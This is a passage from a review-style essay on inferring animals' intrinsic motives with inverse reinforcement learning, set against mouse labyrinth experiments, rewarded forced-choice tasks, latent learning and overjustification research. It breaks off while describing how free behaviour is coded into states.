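# Inferring intrinsic motives from behaviour: free behaviour, rewarded laboratory tasks and the limits of inverse reward inference

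## Motives, rewards and inference from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Given the situations the agent met and the choices it made, the methods search for rewards that would make those choices sensible. Engineers use IRL to teach machines human skills. Biologists use it because an animal behaving freely pursues goals that nobody set for it and that it cannot report.

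*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes mice left alone for seven hours of their first night in a cage with bedding, food and water. A short tunnel led from the cage to a dark maze with no food or water. The mice spent 44% of the time in the maze. Mice that had gone without water, and could get some in the maze, spent only slightly longer there (47%). Thirst therefore made little difference to the total time there, and the researchers suspected that patrolling the maze is rewarding in itself.

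The recordings contain only each mouse's path through the maze, including its turns and reversals. The same path could come from curiosity, a search for a better nest or a habit of walking forward in tunnels. Some mice fled into the maze when the investigator lifted the cage lid in the morning, so by then they may also have valued it as a refuge. How much an observer can conclude from such a path depends on the kind of motive and on what the observer wants the answer for.

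### What "intrinsic" means

In most laboratory studies of decisions, the experimenter gives the animal a drop of water for a correct choice. The drop is an explicit reward, meaning one that the experimenter delivers for a chosen action. An intrinsic motive is whatever makes an activity worth doing to the agent without a separate reward, and curiosity is the usual example. Some behaviour fits neither definition. A mouse that drinks from the bottle in its own cage, for example, receives no reward from an experimenter, but it is not drinking for the sake of drinking either. Authors treat such cases differently, so the word "intrinsic" has at least three senses.

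In its loosest sense, "intrinsic" means that the experimenter provides no explicit reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the explicit rewards of trained tasks with the unobservable intrinsic motivations of natural behaviour, and describes the reward behind both water seeking and home seeking as intrinsic. The distinction matters to the observer, who does not know the goal of natural behaviour in advance, but it describes the experimenter's role and tells us little about the animal.

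People who build learning machines usually define intrinsic motivation more narrowly, as a reward that the agent computes from its own information. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a definition under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on what the agent has already experienced there. A mouse with an informational reward would find a corridor rewarding if it differed from what the mouse expected, but less rewarding on the tenth visit. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes what a brain would need for this: a part that learns, a mechanism that measures how much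 that part knows or has just learned, and a part that uses the measurement to steer behaviour. For instance, the hippocampus might detect that an object is new, and the animal might then handle it.

In an older sense, from psychology, an intrinsically motivated agent does something for its own sake. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. The opportunity to explore stays attractive even when food does not follow it, which counts against the explanation that exploring became attractive by leading to food earlier in the animal's life. A stimulus that is attractive because it predicts food loses its appeal when food stops following it. Baldassarre grants that "for its own sake" is a useful guide to intuition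 but objects that it specifies neither what such motives do nor how they work. This sense also covers cases that the informational sense does not, since a mouse could enjoy running for its own sake in a corridor where it had nothing left to learn.

Thirst is an intrinsic motive only in the sense that no experimenter rewards the animal for acting on it. Although thirst arises inside the body, it differs from curiosity because a thirsty mouse runs to the water to drink, and anything it learns on the way is incidental. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, including those that food triggers, so "internal" is not a synonym for "intrinsic". Curiosity also depends partly on things outside the animal, since Harlow's monkeys needed a puzzle in front of them.

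The same paper also argues that no sharp computational line separates the two kinds of reward. It used simulations to search for the reward functions that gave artificial agents the highest evolutionary fitness. The best ones could produce both kinds of motivation, which differed only in how directly the rewarded behaviour served reproductive success. This is a claim about why animals have the rewards they have, and it leaves open whether a particular mouse left its cage for water or for something else.

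### States, actions and rewards

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward. The state is the model's description of the agent's situation, and the action is what the agent does next. For the mouse, a state can be the junction or dead end where it stands, and an action can be one of the three ways out of a junction. The modeller chooses how to define both, and someone interested in thirst might want the state to include the time since the last drink.

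A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the mouse's habits at that level of detail. A reward function gives a number for each state, or for each state and action, and the model treats the agent as trying to accumulate those numbers. This technical sense of "reward" is easy to confuse with the drop of water itself or with the signal in the animal's brain when the drop arrives. The number in the model need not correspond closely to either.

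Rewards arrive at different times, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. The agent's discounted return is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Suppose that a single drop of water counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and γ is 0.9. In the labyrinth the water port is six steps from the entrance, so a mouse that runs straight there has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. One wrong turn adds two steps and brings the return down to 0.9⁸, about 0.43. With γ at 0.5 even the perfect run is worth less than 0.02, and a mouse like that would hardly set out if anything closer had the slightest appeal.

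The value function, V, gives the discounted future reward that the agent can expect from a state. In the example, the junction next to the port has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.9. The mouse goes there often, but only because it leads to the port. An observer who ranked places by how often the mouse visited them could therefore wrongly conclude that the junction itself is rewarding. Much of the work in IRL consists of distinguishing states that are rewarding in themselves from states that only lead to reward.

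### The problem turned round

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of recovering an unknown reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. The observer knows the states, the actions and where each action leads. In the easy version the observer also knows the agent's entire policy, but more realistically has only a finite set of observed paths. Calling the behaviour optimal assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, or a weaker one of the same kind, behaviour would be no guide to what the agent wants. Even with it, the paper stressed, many reward functions fit the same policy.

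Ng and Russell had two uses for inverse reinforcement learning in mind. The first was scientific, because if reinforcement learning is a model of how people and animals learn, researchers have to find out which reward a given creature is pursuing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list bee foraging and birdsong as examples. The second was to build capable agents by having a machine infer what a skilled person is trying to achieve and then learn to achieve it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what is to their knowledge the largest published application. Engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%.

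An engineer can accept a wrong reward function if the resulting agent drives well, but a biologist needs the correct one because the reward function is itself the finding. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) draws the same distinction in the early literature, between attempts to characterise the possible rewards and "apprenticeship learning", which aims only to find a policy close to the demonstrated one.

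Ng and Russell argued that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a table of what the animal does in each situation. The labyrinth has 63 junctions with three ways out of each. A table of the mouse's habits needs two probabilities per junction (the third follows from them), or 126 numbers. A reward of 1 at the water port and 0 elsewhere, together with a discount factor and a plan of the maze, yields the correct turn at every junction.

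However, a reward function is more compact than a table of habits only if the mouse wants few things. The labyrinth has 127 places, counting the dead ends, so a reward function with a free number for every place is slightly longer than the table it is meant to replace. Sometimes the habits can also be described more simply than in the table. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated an agent that used no rewards, only four turning biases that were the same at every junction, such as a preference for going on over turning back. It covered the maze with about 87% of the efficiency of a real mouse. Compactness is therefore a much stronger reason to look for a reward function where behaviour converges on a few goals from many starting points, as it does on the water port, than where the animal wanders.

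### What the inference is for

An observer may fit a reward function to the mouse's behaviour during a night in the maze to predict what it will do in the same maze, to predict what it will do elsewhere, or to identify what it wanted. Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others.

To check predictions in the same maze, researchers fit a model to part of the record and score it on the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues did this with models that used only the last few places the mouse had visited. If the mouse chose evenly among three exits, there would be 1.59 bits of uncertainty about each turn, and their best models reduced this to about 1.24. These models include no motive, so a reward function that merely matched their accuracy would have no special claim to explain the mouse's behaviour. A reward function can even fit perfectly while only restating the animal's habits.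 Rawat and Rust point out that one can fit any observed policy perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability.

Predicting behaviour under new conditions is a harder test of a reward model. Suppose somebody opens a wall in the maze and creates a shortcut to the port. A model that places the reward on the water predicts that the mouse will use the shortcut once it knows about it, while a model that places a reward on each habitual turn predicts that it will keep to the old route. Both may have fitted the earlier nights equally well. Rawat and Rust show more generally that rewards implying identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour when actions lead to different places.

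Economists who infer preferences from choices mostly do so to make this kind of prediction. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax had varied too little for past data to show the effect of a lower one. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the existing tax and then computed how they would behave under others. Such a prediction requires the right account of what the agent knows as well as what it wants, and a mouse's knowledge is hard to infer from the rewards it has collected. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, conclude from computational modelling that much of a mouse's learning in a labyrinth takes place before it has found any reward there.

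Naming the motive requires another kind of evidence. A reward function that predicted the mouse's movements in ten different mazes would still only assign numbers to places or actions, and "curiosity" is an interpretation of those numbers. To support that interpretation, an investigator must find out what makes the reward rise and fall. Baldassarre suggests looking at timing. Hunger subsides after a meal and returns as the body uses up the food, while interest in a particular piece of information tends to disappear permanently once the animal has it.

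The labyrinth mice do not fit either pattern neatly. They kept exploring all night, and they were most likely to re-enter the maze within a minute of returning to the cage, when an appetite for exploring should have been weakest if it worked like hunger. Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. The mouse may have returned only to check that the way home was still open, or the cage may have seemed dullest right after the mouse had been in the maze. The paths do not show which explanation is correct. The researchers propose shutting mice out of the maze for some hours to see whether they explore more when it reopens, as animals deprived of food or water eat or drink more.

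## What tasks with explicit rewards show and what they hide

Most laboratories give an animal a motive so that they don't have to guess it. The experimenter makes the animal thirsty, rewards correct answers with water and studies how the animal arrives at them. In the standard design, the two-alternative forced-choice task, the animal gives one of two answers on every trial, such as "left" or "right". Much of what neuroscientists know about decisions in mice, rats and monkeys comes from tasks like this.

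### Training a mouse to report what it sees

Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, describe one such task from the first day to the last. Their consortium, the International Brain Laboratory, ran the same task with the same equipment in seven laboratories in three countries.

Training starts with surgery, in which the experimenter cements a small bar to the mouse's skull to hold its head still in front of a screen later. After the mouse recovers, it goes on restricted water, gets used to handling, and spends three days with its head fixed for up to an hour at a time. A striped pattern appears on the left, on the right or in the centre of the screen, and the mouse gets a drop of sweetened water whenever the pattern is in the centre. The wheel under its forepaws is locked, so the mouse learns where the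 pattern should be before it can use the wheel to move it there.

On the fourth day the experimenter unlocks the wheel. The pattern now appears on the left or the right, and turning the wheel moves it. If the mouse brings the pattern to the centre, it receives 3 microlitres of water. If it moves the pattern the other way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait two seconds.

The task then gets harder in steps, a procedure known as shaping. The first patterns are easy to see, but as the mouse improves, the software adds fainter ones and finally a blank screen, where the mouse can only guess. After an error on an easy pattern, the software tends to show the same pattern again, so a mouse that always turns the wheel one way gets few rewards. Once the mouse completes more than 200 trials in a session, it has to turn the wheel twice as far, and its drop shrinks gradually to 1.5 microlitres so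 that it will do more trials.

The finished product is a psychometric curve, which gives the probability P that the mouse reports "right" at each contrast c (negative when the pattern is on the left):

P = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · ½[1 + erf((c − μ)/σ)]

Here γ is a lapse rate, not the discount factor. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P rises from γ to 1 − λ. The position of the curve, μ, measures the mouse's bias towards one side, and σ measures how much contrast it needs. The lapse rates γ and λ are the error rates that remain when the pattern is obvious. With γ at 0.05 and λ at 0.10, the mouse answers "right" to 5% of the most obvious patterns on the left and misses 10% of the most obvious ones on the right.

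Of the 206 mice that started training, 140 reached the required standard, after an average of 18.4 days and about 10,800 trials. The fastest took 3 days and the slowest 59. Only 14 of the other 66 plainly failed to learn within 40 days. Half of the 66 died, fell ill or were affected by practical problems such as broken equipment.

### What a known goal makes possible

An observer can call a turn in the labyrinth a mistake only by assuming that the mouse was heading somewhere. In the box, the experimenter knows which answer is rewarded and so can learn from the mouse's errors. A mouse that does badly on faint patterns and well on plain ones probably has trouble seeing the faint ones, since it has no obvious reason to prefer the noise burst that follows a wrong answer.

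The experimenter can also change what the mouse expects without changing the reward. In a later stage of training, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of trials and then switched to favouring the other side. Ninety-eight mice mastered this version. When the screen was blank, how often they answered "right" differed by 28.5 percentage points between the two kinds of stretch. A correct answer earned the same drop on either side, so a change in reward cannot explain the shift. It probably reflects a belief about where the pattern was likely to be, although repeating recent successful answers would produce a shift in the same direction.

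Repetition also helps, with sessions averaging 719 trials and the consortium collecting more than five million choices in all. Fixing the head also gives researchers ready access to the brain and continuous control over what the animal sees, which *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* lists among the reasons for the design.

Trained mice behaved so similarly across laboratories that a computer program using a mouse's performance to identify where it was trained was right only 12% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this similarity follows from the consortium's definition of a trained mouse, which required low bias, low lapse rates and good sensitivity. However, Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test with a looser standard, 80% correct on easy patterns, and the program still could not identify the laboratory. The speed of learning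 did differ between laboratories. *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents* attributes this variation to handling and to differences between individual mice.

### What the box leaves out

An experiment that supplies the goal cannot show what the animal would have pursued by itself. Applied to a well-trained mouse, inverse reinforcement learning would at best recover the reward rule that the experimenter wrote. That would be a useful check on the method, but it would reveal nothing new about the mouse. Thirst makes water matter more than usual, and the apparatus removes most ways of acting on other motives. A head-fixed mouse can only turn the wheel left, turn it right or do nothing, so it cannot go back to its nest or inspect a corner.

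The trials are also very short, with a median of about half a second from the appearance of the pattern to the outcome. A choice on one trial has little effect on what the next trial offers. By comparison, a labyrinth mouse had typically made about 450 turning decisions by the time it had visited half of the maze's dead ends. A motive that becomes apparent only over hundreds of decisions would be hard to see in trials like these.

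Even in a trained task, the animal may be looking further ahead than the current trial. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) recounts a finding by Masís and colleagues (2023) that rats with longer reaction times collected less reward per unit of time at the start of training but learned faster. The effect was larger when the researchers forced rats to respond quickly or slowly. An observer who scored each trial separately would have called the slow rats inefficient, when they may have been giving up water now for more later. The paper makes no claim about how heavily the rats discounted the future, and a difference in learning strategy could produce similar results.

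Training may be another problem. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, argues that the brain circuits formed by training an animal to repeat one action 10,000 times have little in common with those it uses naturally. He points out that a wild mouse, which grows from newborn to parent in six weeks, is unlikely to practise any action that often. His argument is more conjecture than finding. As he notes, researchers usually start recording from the brain after the animal has learned the task, so there is little evidence about how training changed the brain.

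### Mice that change strategy while the payment stays the same

Researchers long treated errors on easy trials as momentary slips scattered at random through the session, as if the mouse flipped a weighted coin before each trial to decide whether to pay attention. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this view on 37 mice trained in the consortium's task. They used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side.

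Their model assumes that the mouse is always in one of several hidden states and that each state has its own rule for choosing:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁·(contrast) + w₂ + w₃·(previous choice) + w₄·(previous side)

The weights w₁ to w₄ differ between states. A mouse that wanted as much water as possible would have a large w₁ and set the other weights to zero, because only the pattern indicates the correct answer. After each trial, the mouse stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The researchers estimated the weights and switching probabilities from the choices alone, then checked the model's predictions on choices they had left out of the fitting.

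Three states described most of the mice well. In the engaged state, the mouse's answers followed the pattern closely. In the other two, the biased states, it strongly favoured the left or the right. One mouse that was 80% correct overall was 90% correct when engaged and about 60% correct when biased. The median mouse was engaged for 69% of its trials, and mice changed state at least once in 83% of sessions. Engaged periods typically lasted 24 trials and biased ones 12 or 13. If slips were independent and occurred on a fifth of trials, runs of them would average 1.25 trials.

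The three-state model predicted choices 2.8% more accurately than the coin-flip model. The gain was modest on any single trial, but it appeared in all 37 mice. The three-state model also outperformed a model in which the mouse's strategy drifts gradually. Models with four or five states did slightly better, but the researchers preferred three for simplicity, so the results don't firmly establish the exact number of states.

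The payment rule did not change during these 90 trials, but the mouse's behaviour did, so something other than the payment must have been varying. It is harder to establish whether that was a motive. The model assigns each state a choice rule but no reward, so "engaged" describes how closely the answers follow the pattern. Ashwood and colleagues list exploration, incomplete learning and a limited capacity to process information as possible causes. Thirst wearing off is another obvious candidate, but they found no consistent sign of it at the end of sessions in a second dataset, from mice that judged the rate of a flashing light. They suspect that the sessions ended too early to show it. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* reports that, in a touch task, most of the trials on which mice did not respond at all came in blocks at the end of the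 session, and interprets these trials as disengagement. Not responding may be a better sign of lost interest in water than answering carelessly.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, offer a different explanation for errors on easy trials. Their rats judged whether a series of clicks or flashes was fast or slow and went to a port on the right or left for water. The researchers proposed that a rat which is unsure how much each port pays will sometimes try the one that currently looks worse. If Q_R and Q_L are the payoffs that the rat expects from the right and left ports, then

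P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q_R − Q_L)))

where β is larger when the rat is more certain about the payoffs. This is soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are more likely but never guaranteed. Suppose that on an obviously fast trial Q_L is 0 and βQ_R is 2. The rat then goes right 88% of the time and makes 12% errors. If the experimenter makes the drop on the right one and a half times as large, βQ_R becomes 3 and errors fall to 5%. On an obviously slow trial Q_R is 0 and Q_L has not changed, so the error rate should stay where it was. A rat that was simply not listening could not tell fast trials from slow ones, so a larger drop on the right should change its errors on both.

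The rats behaved as the exploration account predicts. They made fewer errors on fast trials when the drop on the right was larger and more when it was smaller, while errors on slow trials did not change. Each of these tests used only three rats, but a further experiment with five, in which the wrong port sometimes gave a reward on fast trials, also changed errors on one side only. Inattention alone is therefore a poor explanation for these rats' errors. It could still explain some of the errors made by Ashwood's mice, a different species doing a different task, and an animal could both explore on some trials and lose interest for long stretches.

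Exploration in this sense serves the reward, since the rat samples the worse port to get more water in the long run. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a more intrinsic motive, in which a mouse strapped into a box may keep its general drive to explore but can explore only by giving wrong answers. One result from the rats counts against this stronger claim. On occasional trials a light showed which port would give water, and the rats then chose correctly about 99% of the time. A general urge to try the other port should have caused more errors on those trials.

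### A night in the labyrinth

In the labyrinth, the mice spent seven-hour nights free of almost all the constraints that the box imposes. Nobody trained them or divided the night into trials. Rosenberg and colleagues tested 20 mice. Ten had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at a port in one of the maze's 64 dead ends. The other ten had water in the cage, and the researchers excluded one of them because it hardly entered the maze.

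All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. The port gave about 30 microlitres at a time and then stayed dry for 90 seconds. The mice could have waited there, but they usually wandered off. Early trips from the entrance to the port could take hundreds of steps. The rate of wrong turns then fell to about a third of its starting value over roughly ten rewards, and late in the night about 75% of trips were perfect. At least five of the mice also abruptly began taking long, direct routes to the port from other parts of the maze.

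After four mice had learned the way to the water, the researchers rotated the maze, or only its floor, by 180 degrees to check that the mice were not following a scent trail. Any marks on the rotated parts now led to the opposite dead end. Three of the mice went straight to the water, and the fourth visited the wrong place once before finding it.

Water changed what the mice did in the maze much more than how long they spent there. Thirsty mice spent 47% of the night in the maze and the other group 44%. Rosenberg and colleagues classified this time as walking directly to water, walking directly home, or exploring. Exploring took up 84% of the thirsty mice's time in the maze and 95% of the other group's, or about 39% and 42% of the whole night, so access to water did not seem to reduce exploration much.

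Two features of the design limit what this comparison can prove about motives. "Exploring" covers everything except a direct walk to the water or the exit, including grooming and naps, so the label does not identify a motive. The two groups also differed in how thirsty they were and whether their maze contained water. Thirst might have reduced exploration while the chance of finding water increased it, and the totals would hide both effects.

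### Testing the thousandfold difference

Rosenberg and colleagues report that mice learned 1,000 times faster in the labyrinth than in forced-choice tasks. They compared the tasks by the bits of information learned per reward. The route from the entrance to the port passes six junctions with three options each, so learning it takes 6 × log₂3, or about 9.5 bits. The mice needed about ten rewards to learn it, or roughly one bit per reward. A mouse in the wheel task may need 5,000 rewards to learn a rule worth one bit.

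Meister gives a general formula for how much an animal has learned when its performance is imperfect. For a task with two stimuli and two answers, of which the animal gets a fraction p right, it is

L = 2[1 + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

At p = 0.5 the animal has learned nothing, and at p = 1 it has learned 2 bits. A mouse that is 85% correct after 10,000 trials has learned about 0.78 bits, or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per trial. These figures are rough: the most an animal can learn from this task is 2 bits by this measure but only 1 bit by the one in the labyrinth study. Meister says that his estimates could be off by a factor of two, but that this does not matter when the gap is a factor of 10,000.

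The choice of what to divide by matters much more, because dividing the same 10 bits and 1 bit by other quantities gives very different ratios. Rewards are an odd unit, since a drop in the labyrinth was 10 to 20 times as large as one in the consortium's box. The labyrinth mice also made thousands of turns that earned no water but from which they could still learn the layout.

| Learning per | Labyrinth | Wheel task | Approximate ratio |
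|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 1 bit | 0.0002 bits | 5,000 |
| millilitre of water | 33 bits | 0.07–0.13 bits | 250–500 |
| hour in the apparatus | 10 bits | 0.04 bits or more | up to 280 |
| decision | 0.002–0.005 bits | 0.0001 bits | 20–50 |

The hourly figure for the wheel task assumes 18 daily sessions of at most 90 minutes. Rosenberg and colleagues reached a ratio of 6,000 per unit of time by counting the whole month of training, including the hours the mouse spent in its home cage. Mice learned faster in the labyrinth in every version of the comparison, so the difference is real, but "a thousandfold" depends heavily on counting only rewards as experience.

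Meister's survey suggests that the difference comes from the arbitrary rules of the slow tasks rather than from the animal's freedom. Finding the way through tunnels to water is a normal problem for a mouse, unlike turning a wheel to move stripes on a screen. Animals learn some tasks with two stimuli and two answers quickly and others very slowly, so the format cannot be responsible. Handling and separate trials evidently do not prevent fast learning either. In older maze experiments, a person put the rat in a start box and picked it up at the end of every run, yet rats learned about ten correct turns from about ten successes.

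Meister suggests that the mouse finds such a rule hard to believe. If it considers the rule 1,000 times less plausible than an ordinary one, it should need evidence 1,000 times stronger. That alone would not require thousands of trials, because evidence multiplies. If each trial doubled the odds in favour of the rule, ten trials would make up the 1,000-fold difference. The explanation works only if each trial provides very little evidence. If each raised the odds by 0.1%, the mouse would need about 6,900 trials. Meister suggests this could happen because accidental coincidences compete with the rule. If the mouse has an itch on one side and water happens to come from that side three times running, the itch may seem the better clue for a while.

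A single learning rate can also hide the fact that parts of a task improve at different speeds. *Mechanical problem solving in Goffin's cockatoos* (2024) describes birds learning to open a lockbox. Their solution times dropped steeply over the first few successes, but their aim at the parts that mattered improved slowly over many sessions.

### Learning that reward reveals

The labyrinth comparison counts rewards as if they caused the learning. Tolman and Honzik's *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930) shows why this is unsafe. Rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second group never did, and a third group found it only from day 11. The rats without food made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed but stayed well behind the fed group. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, after a single meal in the maze,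 the third group performed as well on day 12 as the group that had found food every day.

One meal could not have taught the rats the whole maze. They must have learned much of the layout earlier and had no reason to use it, which is why psychologists call this latent learning. Reaching the end of the maze also ended the run, which could have been a small reward for the unfed rats all along. That might explain their slow improvement before day 11, but not the sudden change once food appeared.

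The labyrinth mice also learned without a water reward. On their first trip into the maze, most of the 19 mice went to a dead end and then walked straight home, making the correct choice at six junctions in a row. Their route out usually had little in common with their route in, so they were not just retracing their steps. Rosenberg and colleagues found no sudden change in the use of long direct routes in the group with no water in the maze, but they note that these mice may have had an equally good map and no occasion to show it.

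Latent learning makes wandering ambiguous as evidence of motive. A mouse that passes the turning to the port may not know where the port is, or may know and not be thirsty. Introducing a reward can distinguish these possibilities. If the mouse then takes the direct route at the first opportunity, it already knew the way, and its earlier wandering reflected what it wanted at the time.

### When payment changes the motive

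Experiments on people show that rewards sometimes change motives, so a researcher who adds a reward to reveal a motive cannot assume that the motive stays the same. In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971), Edward Deci had students work on a block puzzle in three sessions and secretly watched what they did during a break. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each solution. After the payment stopped, these students spent less of the break on the puzzle than they had before it started, while the unpaid students spent slightly more. The groups were small, and the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

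*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, 1973) found a clearer effect in nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children drew in order to get a certificate, some received the same certificate as a surprise, and some received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom with no certificate on offer. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised. The drop therefore came from drawing in order to get the certificate, not from receiving it. The researchers called this overjustification, because the children seemed to conclude that they had been drawing for the certificate.

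Psychologists then disagreed about how general the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1994), in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this average included dull tasks, which people had no motivation to lose, along with interesting ones. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, they combined 128 experiments and found that expected, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks. The reduction was 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do for the reward. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied that rewards do harm only under certain conditions, and that rewards tied to how well a person performs can leave interest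 intact or raise it.

Both sides found that praise tends to increase interest, that unexpected rewards do little harm, and that the risk comes from promising a tangible reward for something people already enjoy. They still disagree about rewards for doing well.

Forced-choice tasks are fairly safe from this problem, since a mouse is unlikely to have much initial interest in turning the wheel. The risk is greater when an experimenter rewards something the animal does anyway, such as exploring a maze. The effect may not carry over from people to mice, because a child may draw conclusions from a promised reward that a mouse cannot. The labyrinth study does not settle whether it does. Its thirsty mice received water for reaching the port, not for exploring, and the researchers never ran the equivalent of Deci's third session, which would have meant withdrawing the water permanently to see whether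 the mice then explored less than mice that had never received water in the maze.

### Choosing a setting

Supporters of free behaviour often call their experiments naturalistic, but the word is ill defined. Rosenberg and colleagues justify their maze by arguing that tunnels are a natural environment for a burrowing animal. But the tunnels were plastic, and the mice were inbred laboratory animals, alone, with no predators and with food in the cage. An open arena also permits free movement, but Rosenberg and colleagues recount that mice in one such arena took hours to walk once around the edge, apparently because they feared the open space. Researchers would tell readers more by saying which features of an experiment are natural, such as the problem, the surroundings or the freedom to leave.

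Free behaviour also gives the experimenter less control. Each mouse in the labyrinth chose its own sequence of experiences, so no two faced the same series of decisions. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues observe that past failures to reproduce mouse behaviour across laboratories typically involved unconstrained behaviour, such as responses to pain or stress. The labyrinth results were consistent from mouse to mouse, with turning preferences varying by only 3%, but they came from a single laboratory.

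In several designs, the experimenter gives up only some control. In a patch-foraging task, the experimenter sets the rewards, but the animal decides when to leave a site where food runs down as it eats and move to another. Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, gave thirsty mice two options whose chances of reward changed over time, so the mice had to work out from recent results which was better. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* describes an automated home cage with water dispensers, where undisturbed mice choose between different amounts or chances of water. The experimenter still chooses the reward in all these designs, so they are better suited to studying how animals pursue water or food than to finding out what else they want.

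The choice should therefore depend on what the researcher does not know. If the question is how an animal weighs evidence, few designs are better than a forced-choice task, because the payoff is known and the researcher has one less thing to infer. If the question is what the animal wants, the animal needs at least two worthwhile things to do and the freedom to ignore the one the experimenter has in mind. It should also return to the same places often enough for its choices to form a pattern, as the labyrinth mice did, taking about 15,000 steps in a night.

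A free setting is most useful when the experimenter can still change one thing at a time. The labyrinth study varied thirst and the presence of water in the maze together. Their effects could be separated with four groups of mice, thirsty or not, each with or without water in the maze. If the design includes rewards, some animals should never receive any, and others should be observed after the rewards stop. The researcher should also record each animal's behaviour from its first contact with the apparatus, since it may have learned much of what it knows before the first reward.

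## Recording free behaviour and fitting a single reward

A recording of a freely behaving animal is a stream of video frames or positions. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a list of situations and what the animal did in each. To convert the recording into this list, researchers must decide how to track the animal, what counts as a state or an action, and how long a step lasts. These decisions limit which motives the fit can find.

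### From positions to states

Behaviour in a maze is fairly easy to code because the walls already divide the space into places. The labyrinth has 127 nodes, which are its junctions and ends, and a mouse's position determines which node it is at. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used one-second time steps and modelled up to four actions at each node: stay, go left, go right or reverse.

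How a step is defined affects the result. If a step is a move to the next node, a mouse that naps in a dead end for ten minutes contributes one visit, just like a mouse that looks in and leaves. If a step is one second, the nap contributes 600 decisions to stay. The definition also changes what the discount factor means. At 0.9 per move, the reward for water six moves away is discounted to about half its full value, but at 0.9 per second, the reward for water a minute away is discounted to less than 0.2%.

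Treating nodes as states also assumes that the mouse knows where it is in the dark. Ke and colleagues assumed that the labyrinth mice acted optimally for their goals, because the mice began taking the best route to the water within the first hour. This evidence supports the assumption better for the rest of the night than for the first hour, and better for the route to the water than for corners that a mouse rarely visited.

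Position can also be the wrong thing to record. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the roundworm *C. elegans* on plates with one end warmer than the other. A worm cannot perceive where it is on the plate, so they described its state by the temperature it felt, T, and how fast that temperature was changing, dT. Including dT was reasonable because earlier work had shown that a type of sensory neuron called AFD responds to it. Software tracked individual worms for an hour, and the researchers converted each track into a series of temperatures. However, T and dT cannot distinguish a worm crawling along a line of constant temperature from one that has stopped.

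### From video to syllables

An open arena has no junctions, so researchers often code what the animal's body is doing and ignore where it is. Ke and colleagues analysed depth-camera video of mice wandering around an empty arena without explicit rewards. A program called MoSeq had already divided the video into syllables, which are brief, recurring units of movement such as sniffing or grooming. MoSeq models the mouse as always being in one of a limited number of hidden states, each with its own equation for predicting the next posture from the last few. It searches for the equations and switching times that best fit the video, and each stretch of video described by one equation is a syllable.

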